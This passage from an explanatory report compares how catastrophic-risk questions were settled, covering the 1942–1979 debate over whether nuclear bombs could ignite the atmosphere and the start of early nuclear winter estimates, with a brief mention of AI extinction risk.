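# Catastrophic-risk questions settled by theory and those left open for decades: four cases and AI

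## What it means to settle a question about catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that would kill a large part of humanity or do comparable damage worldwide. Several times since the 1940s, scientists have had to work out whether some activity, often their own, could cause one. Sometimes they calculated an answer within months or a few years. In other cases, competent people have published incompatible answers for decades.

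Four cases show both outcomes. In 1942 physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a reaction that would burn through the whole atmosphere. In 1982 scientists proposed that smoke from cities burning after a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to chill the planet, an effect called nuclear winter. In 1999 a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States set off public alarm that its collisions might create something able to destroy the Earth, though physicists had published a calculation on one such danger in 1983. In 2011 a dispute broke out over the risk that a pathogen might escape from gain-of-function research, which here means experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties, such as the ability to spread between mammals. People now ask the same sort of question about advanced artificial intelligence. At the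 end of 2023, *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, an essay from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, noted that AI researchers had no agreed method for calculating the chance of extinction.

Scientists can safely test most ordinary questions by experiment, but not questions about catastrophe. A chemist who wants to know whether two substances explode on contact can mix a few grams behind a screen. Nobody can do that with the atmosphere because, as AI Impacts points out, a bad result would leave no survivors to observe it. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave many observers, but the harm would still be irreversible. The astronomer Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, remarked that nobody could verify the long-term effects of nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". Smaller trials can also mislead. The nuclear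 powers had exploded hundreds of megatons in atmospheric tests without any detectable change in climate, but Sagan explained that these tests were spread over many years and took place above deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

In *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called questions "trans-scientific" if they can be put to science but science cannot answer them. One of his examples is the chance of a catastrophic accident at a nuclear reactor, which engineers had calculated at around one in ten million per reactor per year. He wrote that checking such a figure directly would require building something like 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Even that might not settle the question, because only one accident would be expected in those ten million reactor-years, and there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing none if the calculated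 figure were exactly right.

For Weinberg, the obstacle to experiment is expense and time. No budget would make it acceptable to test a global catastrophe, because the trial would itself be the harm. Theory can still answer a question that experiment cannot, if the theory is good enough. A letter replying to Weinberg in the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, argued for separating questions that science inherently cannot answer from those it cannot answer yet because present knowledge falls short.

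This report uses three terms to compare how long questions about catastrophe take to settle. A *settled question* is one on which competent experts no longer publish answers that differ enough to change the decision at stake. The *expert spread* is the distance between the highest and lowest answers that competent experts defend at one time. *Time to settlement* is the time from the first serious statement of the danger to when the question is settled.

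The clause about the decision means that a question can be settled even when experts' estimates differ widely. If some experts put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a billion and others at one in a trillion, and a government would stop the activity only above one in a million, the question is settled despite the thousandfold difference. If the estimates run from 1 to 3 per cent and the government would stop at 2, the question is open, though the estimates differ only by a factor of three. One weakness of the definition is that experts may stop publishing because they are bored or lack funds, which outsiders can mistake for agreement. A question can also meet the definition and be settled wrongly.

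### Fact, decision and acceptable risk

Arguments about catastrophe tend to confuse three questions. The first is the factual question of whether the event could happen, and how often. The second is whether to go ahead. The third is what level of risk is acceptable, meaning the chance of disaster people are willing to take for what they hope to gain.

Weinberg illustrates the difference with the supersonic airliner, which was controversial when he wrote. In his view, experts agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. It was less certain whether the aircraft's exhaust would thin the ozone layer and let more of the harmful light through. Even complete agreement on the medicine and the chemistry would not have settled whether to build the aircraft, because that was a political question that depended on what else the money could buy and on what people valued.

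People can also decide how to handle a risk before they know how large it is. In 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a moratorium on some experiments that combine the DNA of different organisms, for fear of creating dangerous microbes. The next year, a conference at Asilomar, in California, let most of the work resume under strict rules. According to AI Impacts, Berg later said that the group had overestimated the risks but had no data to base its decision on. Years of mostly safe experiments later settled the factual question, and the rules were loosened as the evidence accumulated.

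So the end of a controversy is weak evidence about the truth. *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) likewise objects that the word "closure" covers both a final resolution and a halt that falls short of one. Decision-makers also cannot always wait for the facts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on public risk assessment, observes that when doing nothing is itself one of the options, they must work with imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from expert judgement.

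Acceptable risk has had the least attention. Kent (2003), a Cambridge physicist, found in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may proceed. The few proposed limits differ widely. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth were above three in a million. Kent started from a British rule for radioactive waste, which in effect forbids a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people, and scaled it up to the whole world's population. That population was then about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent rule would allow a yearly risk of at most one in 10<sup>15</sup>. He thought one could argue for a far stricter limit by counting future generations.

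Compton's figure is for one event and Kent's is for a year, so the comparison is rough, but adjusting for that would not close a gap of nine orders of magnitude. None of the gap comes from a disagreement about physics. Some of it may come from the expected benefits, since Compton was thinking of a war against Nazi Germany, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that government agencies may accept considerably higher risks where they see benefits that outweigh them. Kent grants this, but adds that a benefit that justifies a risk cannot make it negligible. Scientists who assess the facts may not set an acceptable level of risk at all. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a review of the Brookhaven collider, the physicists Jaffe, Busza and colleagues judged that established physics firmly excluded a catastrophe, and declined to say what upper limit on the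 probability would be acceptable.

The separation is not complete. A question counts as settled only when the remaining spread cannot change the decision, so a stricter standard of acceptable risk makes the question harder to settle. An argument that satisfies someone with Compton's threshold might not satisfy someone with Kent's.

### Settling a question without a trial

Kent describes two ways physicists have countered fears of a catastrophe. One is to show that the supposed mechanism contradicts well-established principles. The other is to show that if the mechanism existed, people would almost certainly have seen its effects already. Each corresponds to a more general method.

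A *bounding argument* assumes the worst on every uncertain point and shows that catastrophe still does not follow. For example, someone might worry that a large fish tank could burst and flood the living room up to the electric sockets, 30 centimetres above the floor. The tank holds 300 litres (0.3 cubic metres) and the room measures 20 square metres. Even if the tank empties completely and no water soaks into the carpet or runs out under the door, the water will be only 0.3 ÷ 20 = 0.015 metres deep, or 1.5 centimetres, a twentieth of the height of the sockets. The owner does not need to know how glass breaks or how fast carpets absorb water, because no answer to those questions could make the flood deeper.

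Engineers work similarly. Weinberg describes an engineer who is unsure of a new alloy and so uses extra metal to make the part strong enough for the worst conditions he can imagine. The method works well where the margin is wide. If the pessimistic calculation had put the water above the sockets, the owner would have learned very little, because the real flood might still be shallow, and would have had to study carpets after all.

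Jaffe and colleagues point out that no one can put a limit on a risk if pessimistic assumptions may include arbitrarily poor physics, so a person has to judge which assumptions are open to doubt. That judgement can be wrong. If an automatic valve connects the fish tank to the mains, the calculation is still correct but its conclusion is useless. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a flaw in the argument can be much larger than the probability the argument yields.

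The other method relies on a *natural experiment*, a process in nature that has already run the feared event many times, so that people can observe its outcome. Everyday traffic can provide similar evidence. Suppose the driver of a twelve-tonne lorry wonders whether an old village bridge will hold, and a fifteen-tonne milk tanker has crossed it safely every day for twenty years. That makes about 7,300 trials, each with a heavier load than his. If each crossing had the same chance *p* of bringing the bridge down, the chance of 7,300 safe crossings in a row would be (1 − *p*)<sup>7300</sup>, which drops below 5 per cent once *p* exceeds about 1 in 2,400. So he can be fairly confident that the risk is lower than that.

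He cannot say how much lower. The record gives an upper bound on the risk, which Kent insists is different from an estimate, because the true risk may be zero and the record would look the same. Kent judges whether a bound is reassuring enough by asking whether one would go ahead knowing that the risk was equal to it. Plenty of drivers would refuse a known 1 in 2,400 chance of ending up in the river. They would want a second reason to think the bridge safe, such as an engineer's calculation of the load the arch can bear.

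The past trials must also resemble the new one in the relevant respects, and the outcome must be something that observers could have lived to see. People can only ever find that their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence that something capable of destroying it is safe. AI Impacts raises this doubt about one of the collider arguments. The Moon's survival is better evidence, because people on Earth could have noticed its absence. Jaffe and colleagues use this evidence, pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years.

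### Why more research may not narrow the spread

Where neither method works, experts often converge as they learn more, but they may not, and they may converge on the wrong answer. In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster gave the name *negative learning* to cases where new technical information leads scientific beliefs to diverge over time from what later proves to be the right answer. This happened for a period with forecasts of ozone loss, before the Antarctic ozone hole was discovered.

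This can happen to people who reason correctly. Suppose an event would cool a region by 3 degrees. Experts begin with a best estimate of 3.5 degrees and a standard deviation of 1 degree. They then run a series of studies with the same stated precision, but every study omits the same physical process and returns 5 degrees. After *n* studies, the standard rule for combining equally precise evidence gives an estimate of (3.5 + 5*n*) ÷ (1 + *n*) and a standard deviation of 1 ÷ √(1 + *n*).

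| Studies so far | Best estimate (degrees) | Stated 95% range | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 1.5 to 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 4.3 | 2.9 to 5.6 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 4.6 | 3.6 to 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 4.2 to 5.5 | 1.8 |

After three studies, the stated range no longer contains the true value, and more studies of the same kind only make the experts more confident in a wrong answer. The rule treats the studies as independent, but they share an unnoticed omission. Experts who all rely on such studies will agree closely.

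Better knowledge can also widen uncertainty. The climate scientists Hannart, Ghil and colleagues (2013) call this "disconcerting learning" in *Disconcerting learning on climate sensitivity and the uncertain future of uncertainty*, and they attribute it to evidence that is surprising but inconclusive. In their conclusions, which Curry (2013) reproduces at length in *Uncertain future of climate uncertainty*, they distinguish disconcerting learning, which increases the dispersion of a belief, from negative learning, which increases its bias. Either can occur without the other.

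Hannart and colleagues think that the width of the uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the warming that follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is a poor measure of progress in climate science, because evidence can bring experts closer to the truth while making them less certain. Suppose a quantity is either 2 or 6, and experts think there is a 90 per cent chance that it is 2. Their average is 2.4, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A new result then arrives that is nine times as likely if the answer is 6. The odds become even, the average rises to 4 and the standard deviation rises to 2. If the true answer is 6, the experts are now much closer to it but less certain. A second result of equal strength would take them to 90 per cent for 6 and return the standard deviation to 1.2.

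These examples concern uncertainty within a single body of opinion, while the expert spread is the distance between several, but the same mechanisms affect both. If one group accepts a surprising result and another finds it unconvincing, the spread grows even though both groups are competent and know more than before. If every group leaves out the same factor, the spread shrinks, and the question may count as settled until somebody finds what they left out.

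### The dates to compare

Comparing the cases requires several dates for each: when someone first seriously *raised* the danger, when someone *first quantified* it with a calculation others could check, when the question was *settled* (or a note that it is *still open*), and when, if ever, it was *reopened*. A question reopens when a competent expert again defends an answer far enough from other experts' answers to change the decision, or when a new activity falls outside what the old argument covered.

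Some of these dates involve a choice. The time taken to settle the collider question is sixteen years shorter if counted from the public alarm of 1999 than from the calculation of 1983, which dealt with only one of the dangers that later caused concern. In the case of the bomb, the public didn't learn of the fear about the atmosphere until many years afterwards. A "published" answer therefore has to include a report that circulated only among people with clearance, which meant that fewer experts could have objected.

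## Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere? 1942 to 1979

The question arose from early plans for a hydrogen bomb. A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei such as uranium. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that the heat of such a bomb might start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists later called this much larger bomb the Super. In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at Berkeley, California, to discuss it. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski among them.

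Teller asked the group what the same heat would do to air. Nearly four-fifths of air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can form other nuclei and release energy. Such collisions are rare because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, but heat makes the nuclei move faster, so more of them collide hard enough to react. If each patch of burning air heated the air around it enough to burn, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

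Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to travel by train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, at a lake house in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report from Compton's memoirs that the two men thought the danger could not be ruled out without further experiments. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found it "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in full in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Teller accepted this quickly, and so did Oppenheimer on his return. In a 1982 interview, which appears in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said that he had disbelieved the idea from the first minute and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's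 calculations. At Los Alamos, Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski to work out in detail.

### What the physicists had before the test

The report available today, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (Los Alamos report LA-602), by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946. That is thirteen months after Trinity, the first nuclear test, on 16 July 1945. Popular accounts often say the physicists had a finished proof before the test. Both Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) and *Forestalling atmospheric ignition* date a report by Teller and Konopinski to about six months before Trinity.

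There may have been a report earlier than LA-602. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, mentions references to an unpublished report that Konopinski and Teller wrote in 1943, but he has never seen it. He expects that the reasoning before Trinity was similar to that of LA-602, but he is not sure it was the same.

The claim that theory settled the question in advance depends mostly on what Bethe remembered 46 years after the test, when the answer was no longer in doubt. He told Horgan that it had been "absolutely clear" before the test that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and that during the test he worried only that a component he had helped to design might fail.

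A letter written much closer to the event shows less confidence. On 31 October 1945 Teller answered questions about the Super for Fermi, and wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of its igniting the atmosphere. But he thought "the risks were greater when the first atomic bomb was tested", because the conclusions of that time had relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller somewhat exaggerated the old doubt to make the new certainty sound firmer. Still, Teller's reason is a good one. Wiescher and Langanke note that before Trinity nobody had measured how readily the nuclei in question fuse. The Berkeley group had also misjudged another fusion problem, according to Bethe. In 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might ignite liquid deuterium very easily, and they later found it very difficult. That mistake made them overestimate the danger, but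 they had used much the same theory to study whether the atmosphere could ignite.

Some people were uneasy on the day as well. Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. James Conant, one of the project's leaders, wrote afterwards that the flash lasted so much longer than he had expected that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

By the definition used here, the question was probably settled by July 1945 among the few people cleared to discuss it. None of them seems to have defended an answer that would have stopped the test. But LA-602 is not evidence of how good their reasons were, because they did not have it yet.

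### Gains and losses in hot air

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which nuclear reactions add energy to a region of hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. They called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the *safety factor*. If it is above 1, the air loses energy faster than it gains it, and the reaction dies out. Where they were unsure of the physics, they adopted a policy of "exaggerating the dangers", so LA-602 is a bounding argument.

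They first estimated how much energy the reactions would release. Nitrogen was the main concern because air contains so much of it and because it is less stable than oxygen or argon, so its reactions release more energy. Two nitrogen nuclei can turn into several pairs of products. The three men assumed that every reaction would produce magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Complete fusion into silicon would release more, but it happens rarely, and the energy comes off as gamma rays that cannot keep the reaction going. The reaction that Bethe described in his interview, which makes oxygen and carbon, releases only about 10.5 MeV.

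They also needed the cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen striking nitrogen, so they took it to be 2 barns (a barn is 10<sup>−24</sup> square centimetres), roughly the area within which two nuclei touch, and assumed that every touch would cause a reaction. One version of the calculation used this value at all energies. Another reduced it for collisions below about 8.5 MeV, where repulsion holds the nuclei apart and they can react only through quantum tunnelling.

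The gain then follows by multiplication. Physicists often state very high temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees. At 10 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at an average of about 1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup> centimetres per second. A cubic centimetre of air contains about 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> nitrogen nuclei. The energy gained per nucleus is therefore

½ × (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>−24</sup>) × (1.9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 17.7 ≈ 1.3 million MeV per second,

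or 1.3 MeV in a microsecond. The factor of a half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei. The formula in LA-602, which is 0.42 times the square root of the temperature, gives the same result.

The losses come from electrons. In air this hot, electrons have separated from their nuclei, and a fast electron deflected by a nucleus emits X-rays, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes. Electrons are much lighter than nuclei, so they gain energy from them slowly and stay cooler than the nuclei. Cooler electrons radiate less, which helps the fire keep burning. For each temperature of the nuclei, the three men therefore calculated the electron temperature at which the electrons would radiate energy as fast as they received it, and counted that rate as the loss.

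LA-602 argues that even if a fireball were large enough to trap its own radiation, the reactions could supply far less radiation than empty space can hold at these temperatures. A simple calculation supports this. Fusing all the nitrogen in a cubic centimetre of air would release about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> MeV, but filling the same volume with radiation at a temperature of only 1 MeV would take about 9 × 10<sup>31</sup> MeV, some two hundred billion times as much.

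At low temperatures the losses are thousands of times larger than the gains, because so few nuclei overcome their repulsion. As the air gets hotter, the gains rise faster than the losses and the safety factor falls. It is lowest, about 1.6, just above 10 MeV. At that temperature each nitrogen nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV in a microsecond while the air lost about 2.1 MeV. The three men called this fall in the safety factor the only disquieting feature of their results.

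A safety factor of 1.6 is small for an argument about the survival of life on Earth, but there are two reasons to find it more reassuring than it looks. The gain is proportional to the cross section, so if the true cross section is 1 barn instead of 2, the safety factor doubles to 3.2. Also, no bomb heats air to anywhere near 10 MeV, which is about 116 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke estimate that a bomb heats air to a few million degrees, tens of thousands of times cooler.

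LA-602 describes another energy loss, which grows with the size of the fire. X-rays leaving a large volume of hot air are likely to strike hot electrons, which on average give them energy. This process, the reverse of an effect Arthur Compton had discovered, turns more of the heat into radiation, and the three men expected it to quench the reaction within a few hundred metres. They also considered hydrogen, because an explosion over the sea would throw up clouds of steam, and found its reactions with nitrogen less dangerous.

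### How large a bomb would be needed

A reaction that could sustain itself would still need something to start it. The alpha particles from the nitrogen reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they give up their energy. In a smaller ball of hot air, most of them would escape and carry their energy away. A bomb would therefore have to heat a sphere with a radius of 57 metres to the dangerous temperature of 10 MeV. A short calculation gives the energy this would take.

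| Quantity | Recomputed value |
|---|---|
| Volume of the sphere | 776,000 cubic metres |
| Nuclei in that much air | 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
| Average energy of a nucleus at 10 MeV (one and a half times the temperature) | 15 MeV |
| Energy to heat all the nuclei | 6 × 10<sup>32</sup> MeV |
| Energy from 1 kilogram of uranium or plutonium, fissioned completely | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> MeV |
| Material needed | 1.2 million kilograms |

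Konopinski, Marvin and Teller arrived at about 1.5 million kilograms. Their figure should be the higher one, because the table leaves out the electrons, which also have to be heated.

Complete fission of one kilogram releases about as much energy as 20,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly the yield of Trinity. Even if all its energy had heated the nuclei in the air, Trinity would have been more than a million times too small. The three men estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would heat these nuclei, because the rest is lost as radiation. On that estimate, Trinity was too small by a factor of about 150 million.

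They recognised that the Super might be more dangerous in this respect, because burning deuterium radiates much less of its energy inside the bomb. Without the 1 per cent discount, the requirement is the energy from fissioning 1.5 million kilograms of material, or about 30,000 megatons (a megaton is a million tonnes of TNT). The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, yielded 50 megatons.

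The heating calculation is less reassuring for one of the other reactions. It produces oxygen and carbon nuclei, which carry more charge than alpha particles and stop much sooner, so a sphere of only about 7 metres might be enough. The energy needed shrinks with the volume, by a factor of about 540, to some 55 megatons, close to the yield of the Tsar Bomba. This would still be hard in practice, because a bomb of that size weighs many times more than the air in the sphere and would absorb much of the heat. But with hydrogen bombs, the energy needed is no longer millions of times the bomb's yield, so the argument has to rest on the safety factor. This reaction releases 10.5 MeV rather than 17.7, which raises the minimum safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

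The summary of LA-602, partly reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, concludes that energy losses always exceed the gains. On the last page, however, the three men left open a remote chance that "some other less simple mode of burning" might keep going in the atmosphere. They also warned that a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might still cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. In the final paragraph, they judged it unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and an unlimited spread less likely still, but called further work "highly desirable" because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

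The secret official history of the bomb project repeated their results with more confidence, calling the impossibility of igniting the atmosphere "assured by science and common sense". Wellerstein points out that it still left open a "philosophic possibility" of destroying the Earth by some means not yet known.

### Three in a million

LA-602 contains no probability of catastrophe. The best-known number, Compton's limit of three in a million, comes from an interview that the novelist Pearl Buck published in *American Weekly* in 1959. She reported that calculations put the chance slightly below that limit. She also quoted him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Retellings have altered the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller than the figure in Kent.

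Bethe rejected the story twice, attributing the mistake first to Buck and later to Compton. In 1976 he wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of a nuclear explosion igniting the atmosphere. When Kent put the question to him through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and added that it was far too large.

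Kent thinks Compton probably did cite a chance of three in a million. As far as Kent knows, Compton never corrected the article, although it made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. Kent also finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. LA-602 gives a ratio of energy losses to energy gains, and if the ratio is above 1, the reaction dies out every time. A chance of three in a million could only have measured how likely the physicists were to be wrong, and there is no sign that any of them calculated that.

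Bethe's 1991 interview suggests how the figure of three in a million may have arisen. He said that Compton never saw his calculations, let alone Konopinski's better ones, and that the matter was never settled in Compton's mind. Compton may well have had a limit on acceptable risk in mind in 1942, and later been told that the danger was negligible, without ever having a number for it. If so, the figure is some evidence of the risk he was willing to accept, but not of how likely ignition was.

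### Water, a public alarm and a proof

The first challenge after Trinity came in 1946, as the United States prepared Operation Crossroads, a series of Pacific tests that included an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, who won that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote to Bethe to ask whether such a bomb might start fusion in the ocean. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, since his field was matter under high pressure, but he objected to the form of the argument. He doubted that anyone had enough imagination to foresee what might happen in wholly new territory, and to an outsider the case for accepting even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak".

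According to Wellerstein, Bridgman feared that the public would turn against science if it learned that scientists had been casual about the danger; he did not really expect the world to end. His letter reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, on 13 March 1946. Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published Bethe's article "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?". LA-602 followed in August. Wellerstein wonders whether Bridgman's letter prompted it, but has found no proof.

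Historians disagree about how much the problem troubled scientists after that. Wellerstein sees little evidence that it did, while Wiescher and Langanke write that the fear lasted throughout the testing programme and grew with underwater explosions and with hydrogen bombs of many megatons. They point to an accelerator built at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the early 1950s, which physicists used to measure how readily nitrogen fuses with nitrogen and oxygen with oxygen. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the data were for. The same programme also took measurements of deuterium and tritium that Teller needed for the Super, so the accelerator alone does not prove that scientists still feared the end of the world. But it supplied some of the experimental evidence that LA-602 had lacked, and confirmed that Konopinski,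 Marvin and Teller had exaggerated how readily nitrogen fuses.

Experience with hydrogen bombs was also evidence against ignition. A deuterium nucleus has one unit of charge and a nitrogen nucleus has seven, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two deuterium nuclei at the same distance. Weapon designers needed years and an elaborate arrangement of fuel to get deuterium to burn at all. It would be strange if air, with its far stronger repulsion and ordinary density, burned without any such arrangement.

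The public controversy began in November 1975, when H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist in Chicago, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin*. He retold Buck's story and called for the calculations to be repeated on a modern computer. His readers could not consult LA-602, which by Wiescher and Langanke's account stayed secret until 1979. Several physicists replied with scorn, and Bethe replied with his 1976 denial. Bethe agreed with Dudley that there must be no nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good reasons for avoiding one.

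Dudley seems to have got his calculation. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* in *Physical Review A*. They examined the general conditions a nuclear burning wave needs to travel an unlimited distance through a flat layer of gas or liquid. They covered waves in which matter and radiation have about the same temperature and waves in which the matter is much hotter, and they allowed for fusion chain reactions, in which the products of one reaction set off others. They concluded that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a wave "under any circumstances".

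This went further than LA-602, which had analyzed one reaction and had not ruled out more complex kinds of burning. Wellerstein reports that Weaver and Wood also calculated the conditions under which an ocean could burn. It would have to hold about twenty times as much deuterium as the real one (one deuterium atom for every 300 of hydrogen instead of one for every 6,000), and a bomb of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba, would have to set it off. Wellerstein converts that yield to 200 teratons of TNT, but the correct figure is 20 teratons (a teraton is a million megatons).

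He adds that the asteroid which struck Mexico 66 million years ago released about 120 million megatons, six times as much, without igniting the oceans. This is weak evidence, because the impact spread its energy through a huge mass of rock and water and never came near the temperatures in a bomb. The argument therefore depends on the calculation, which has a wide margin because no one could raise the deuterium content of the oceans twentyfold by mistake.

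### Castle Bravo: the same experts get a yield wrong

The physicists who ruled out ignition belonged to the same small community that designed the weapons, and that community could make serious mistakes about fusion. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. Heavy fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

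The designers had misjudged the fuel, a compound of deuterium and lithium. Natural lithium has two isotopes, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that fuses readily with deuterium. The designers counted on this reaction and expected the lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But the fastest neutrons in the explosion also broke up lithium-7, producing tritium and another neutron each time. The extra tritium fused, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the uranium around the fuel.

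An error of the same size in LA-602 would matter where the safety factor is lowest, at 1.6. If the true energy gains were two and a half times what Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated, the factor would fall to 1.6 ÷ 2.5 = 0.64, and nitrogen reactions would heat the air faster than bremsstrahlung could cool it. Only the extra energy loss from the Compton effect could then prevent ignition. At temperatures where the factor is in the thousands, the same error would not change the conclusion. A bomb with two and a half times its predicted yield would also fall far short of the energy needed for the 57-metre sphere, which is about 2,000 times Bravo's 15 megatons.

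The two calculations also had different aims. The designers of Castle Bravo wanted the most likely yield, so wrongly neglecting a reaction led directly to an error in their estimate. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller used the largest cross section they thought reasonable and gave every collision the energy of the most dangerous reaction, which left much less room for the true energy release to exceed their estimate. Like any bounding argument, theirs could still have failed because of a process nobody had thought of. The chance that a safety argument is itself wrong is called argument error, and a formula for it came out of the later debate over particle colliders. For the atmosphere, Oak Ridge's measurements and Weaver and Wood's more general treatment reduced that chance considerably, but both came after the test.

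### Dates for atmospheric ignition

| Stage | Date |
|---|---|
| Raised | July 1942, by Teller at Berkeley |
| First quantified | 1942, by Bethe; the oldest detailed report open to checking today is LA-602, of August 1946 |
| Settled | By July 1945 among physicists with clearance, if Bethe's memory is right; by August 1946 on the documents |
| Time to settlement | Three years at most on Bethe's account, four on the documents |
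| Reopened | March 1946, by Bridgman, for explosions under water; November 1975, by Dudley, in public. Weaver and Wood answered both in 1979 |

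## Nuclear winter: the first estimates, 1982 to 1991

According to a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, the first substantial concern about damage to the atmosphere from a nuclear war was that nitrogen oxides from the fireballs could destroy ozone. Another was that dust from explosions at ground level might block sunlight. In 1982, three years after Weaver and Wood showed that no bomb could set the atmosphere alight, the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks added smoke from burning cities to these concerns. Their article, "The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon", appeared in the Swedish journal *Ambio*.

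### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion gives off enough heat to start fires far beyond the area it flattens. *Climate and Smoke*, a January 1990 review of nuclear winter research by Turco, Toon and colleagues, estimated that an average warhead of 400 kilotons, exploded in the air, could burn 300 to 500 square kilometres. When wood, oil, plastics and asphalt burn, they give off soot, fine particles of black carbon that absorb sunlight far more strongly than the pale smoke of a smouldering forest does.

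Hot air carries the soot upwards. In simulations of city-sized fires, most of it ended up in the middle and upper troposphere, the layer of the atmosphere that contains the weather, and perhaps a tenth in the stratosphere, the dry layer above. Rain normally clears smoke from the troposphere within a few weeks, but no rain falls in the stratosphere. Soot can also climb after the fire is out, because it absorbs sunlight and warms the surrounding air, which then rises. In the simulations, soot that escaped the rain by rising this way stayed up for about a year.

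Meanwhile the ground receives less sunlight. The oceans cool slowly because they store so much heat, but the interior of a continent can cool within days. Rainfall also drops, because a cold surface under a warm layer of smoke produces few of the rising air currents that form rain clouds. Frost in the growing season or a failed monsoon can then destroy harvests in countries that were never bombed. Turco and colleagues thought these crop failures might kill more people than the explosions.

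### Six uncertain numbers

How much cooling follows depends above all on the *soot injection*, the mass of black carbon that reaches the upper atmosphere. Scientists measure it in teragrams (Tg), and 1 Tg is a million tonnes. It is a product:

soot injection = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel × share that reaches the upper atmosphere × share that survives the rain.

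The table gives an example with round numbers. Four of the factors are uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and the other two by a factor of three.

| Factor | Central value | Uncertain by | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned | 200,000 km² | 2 | 100,000 km² | 400,000 km² |
| Fuel per square kilometre | 40,000 tonnes | 2 | 20,000 tonnes | 80,000 tonnes |
| Share of the fuel that burns | 50% | 2 | 25% | 100% |
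| Soot per unit of fuel | 2% | 3 | 0.67% | 6% |
| Share reaching the upper atmosphere | 30% | 3 | 10% | 90% |
| Share surviving the rain | 50% | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| **Soot injection** | **12 Tg** | **144** | **0.08 Tg** | **1,700 Tg** |

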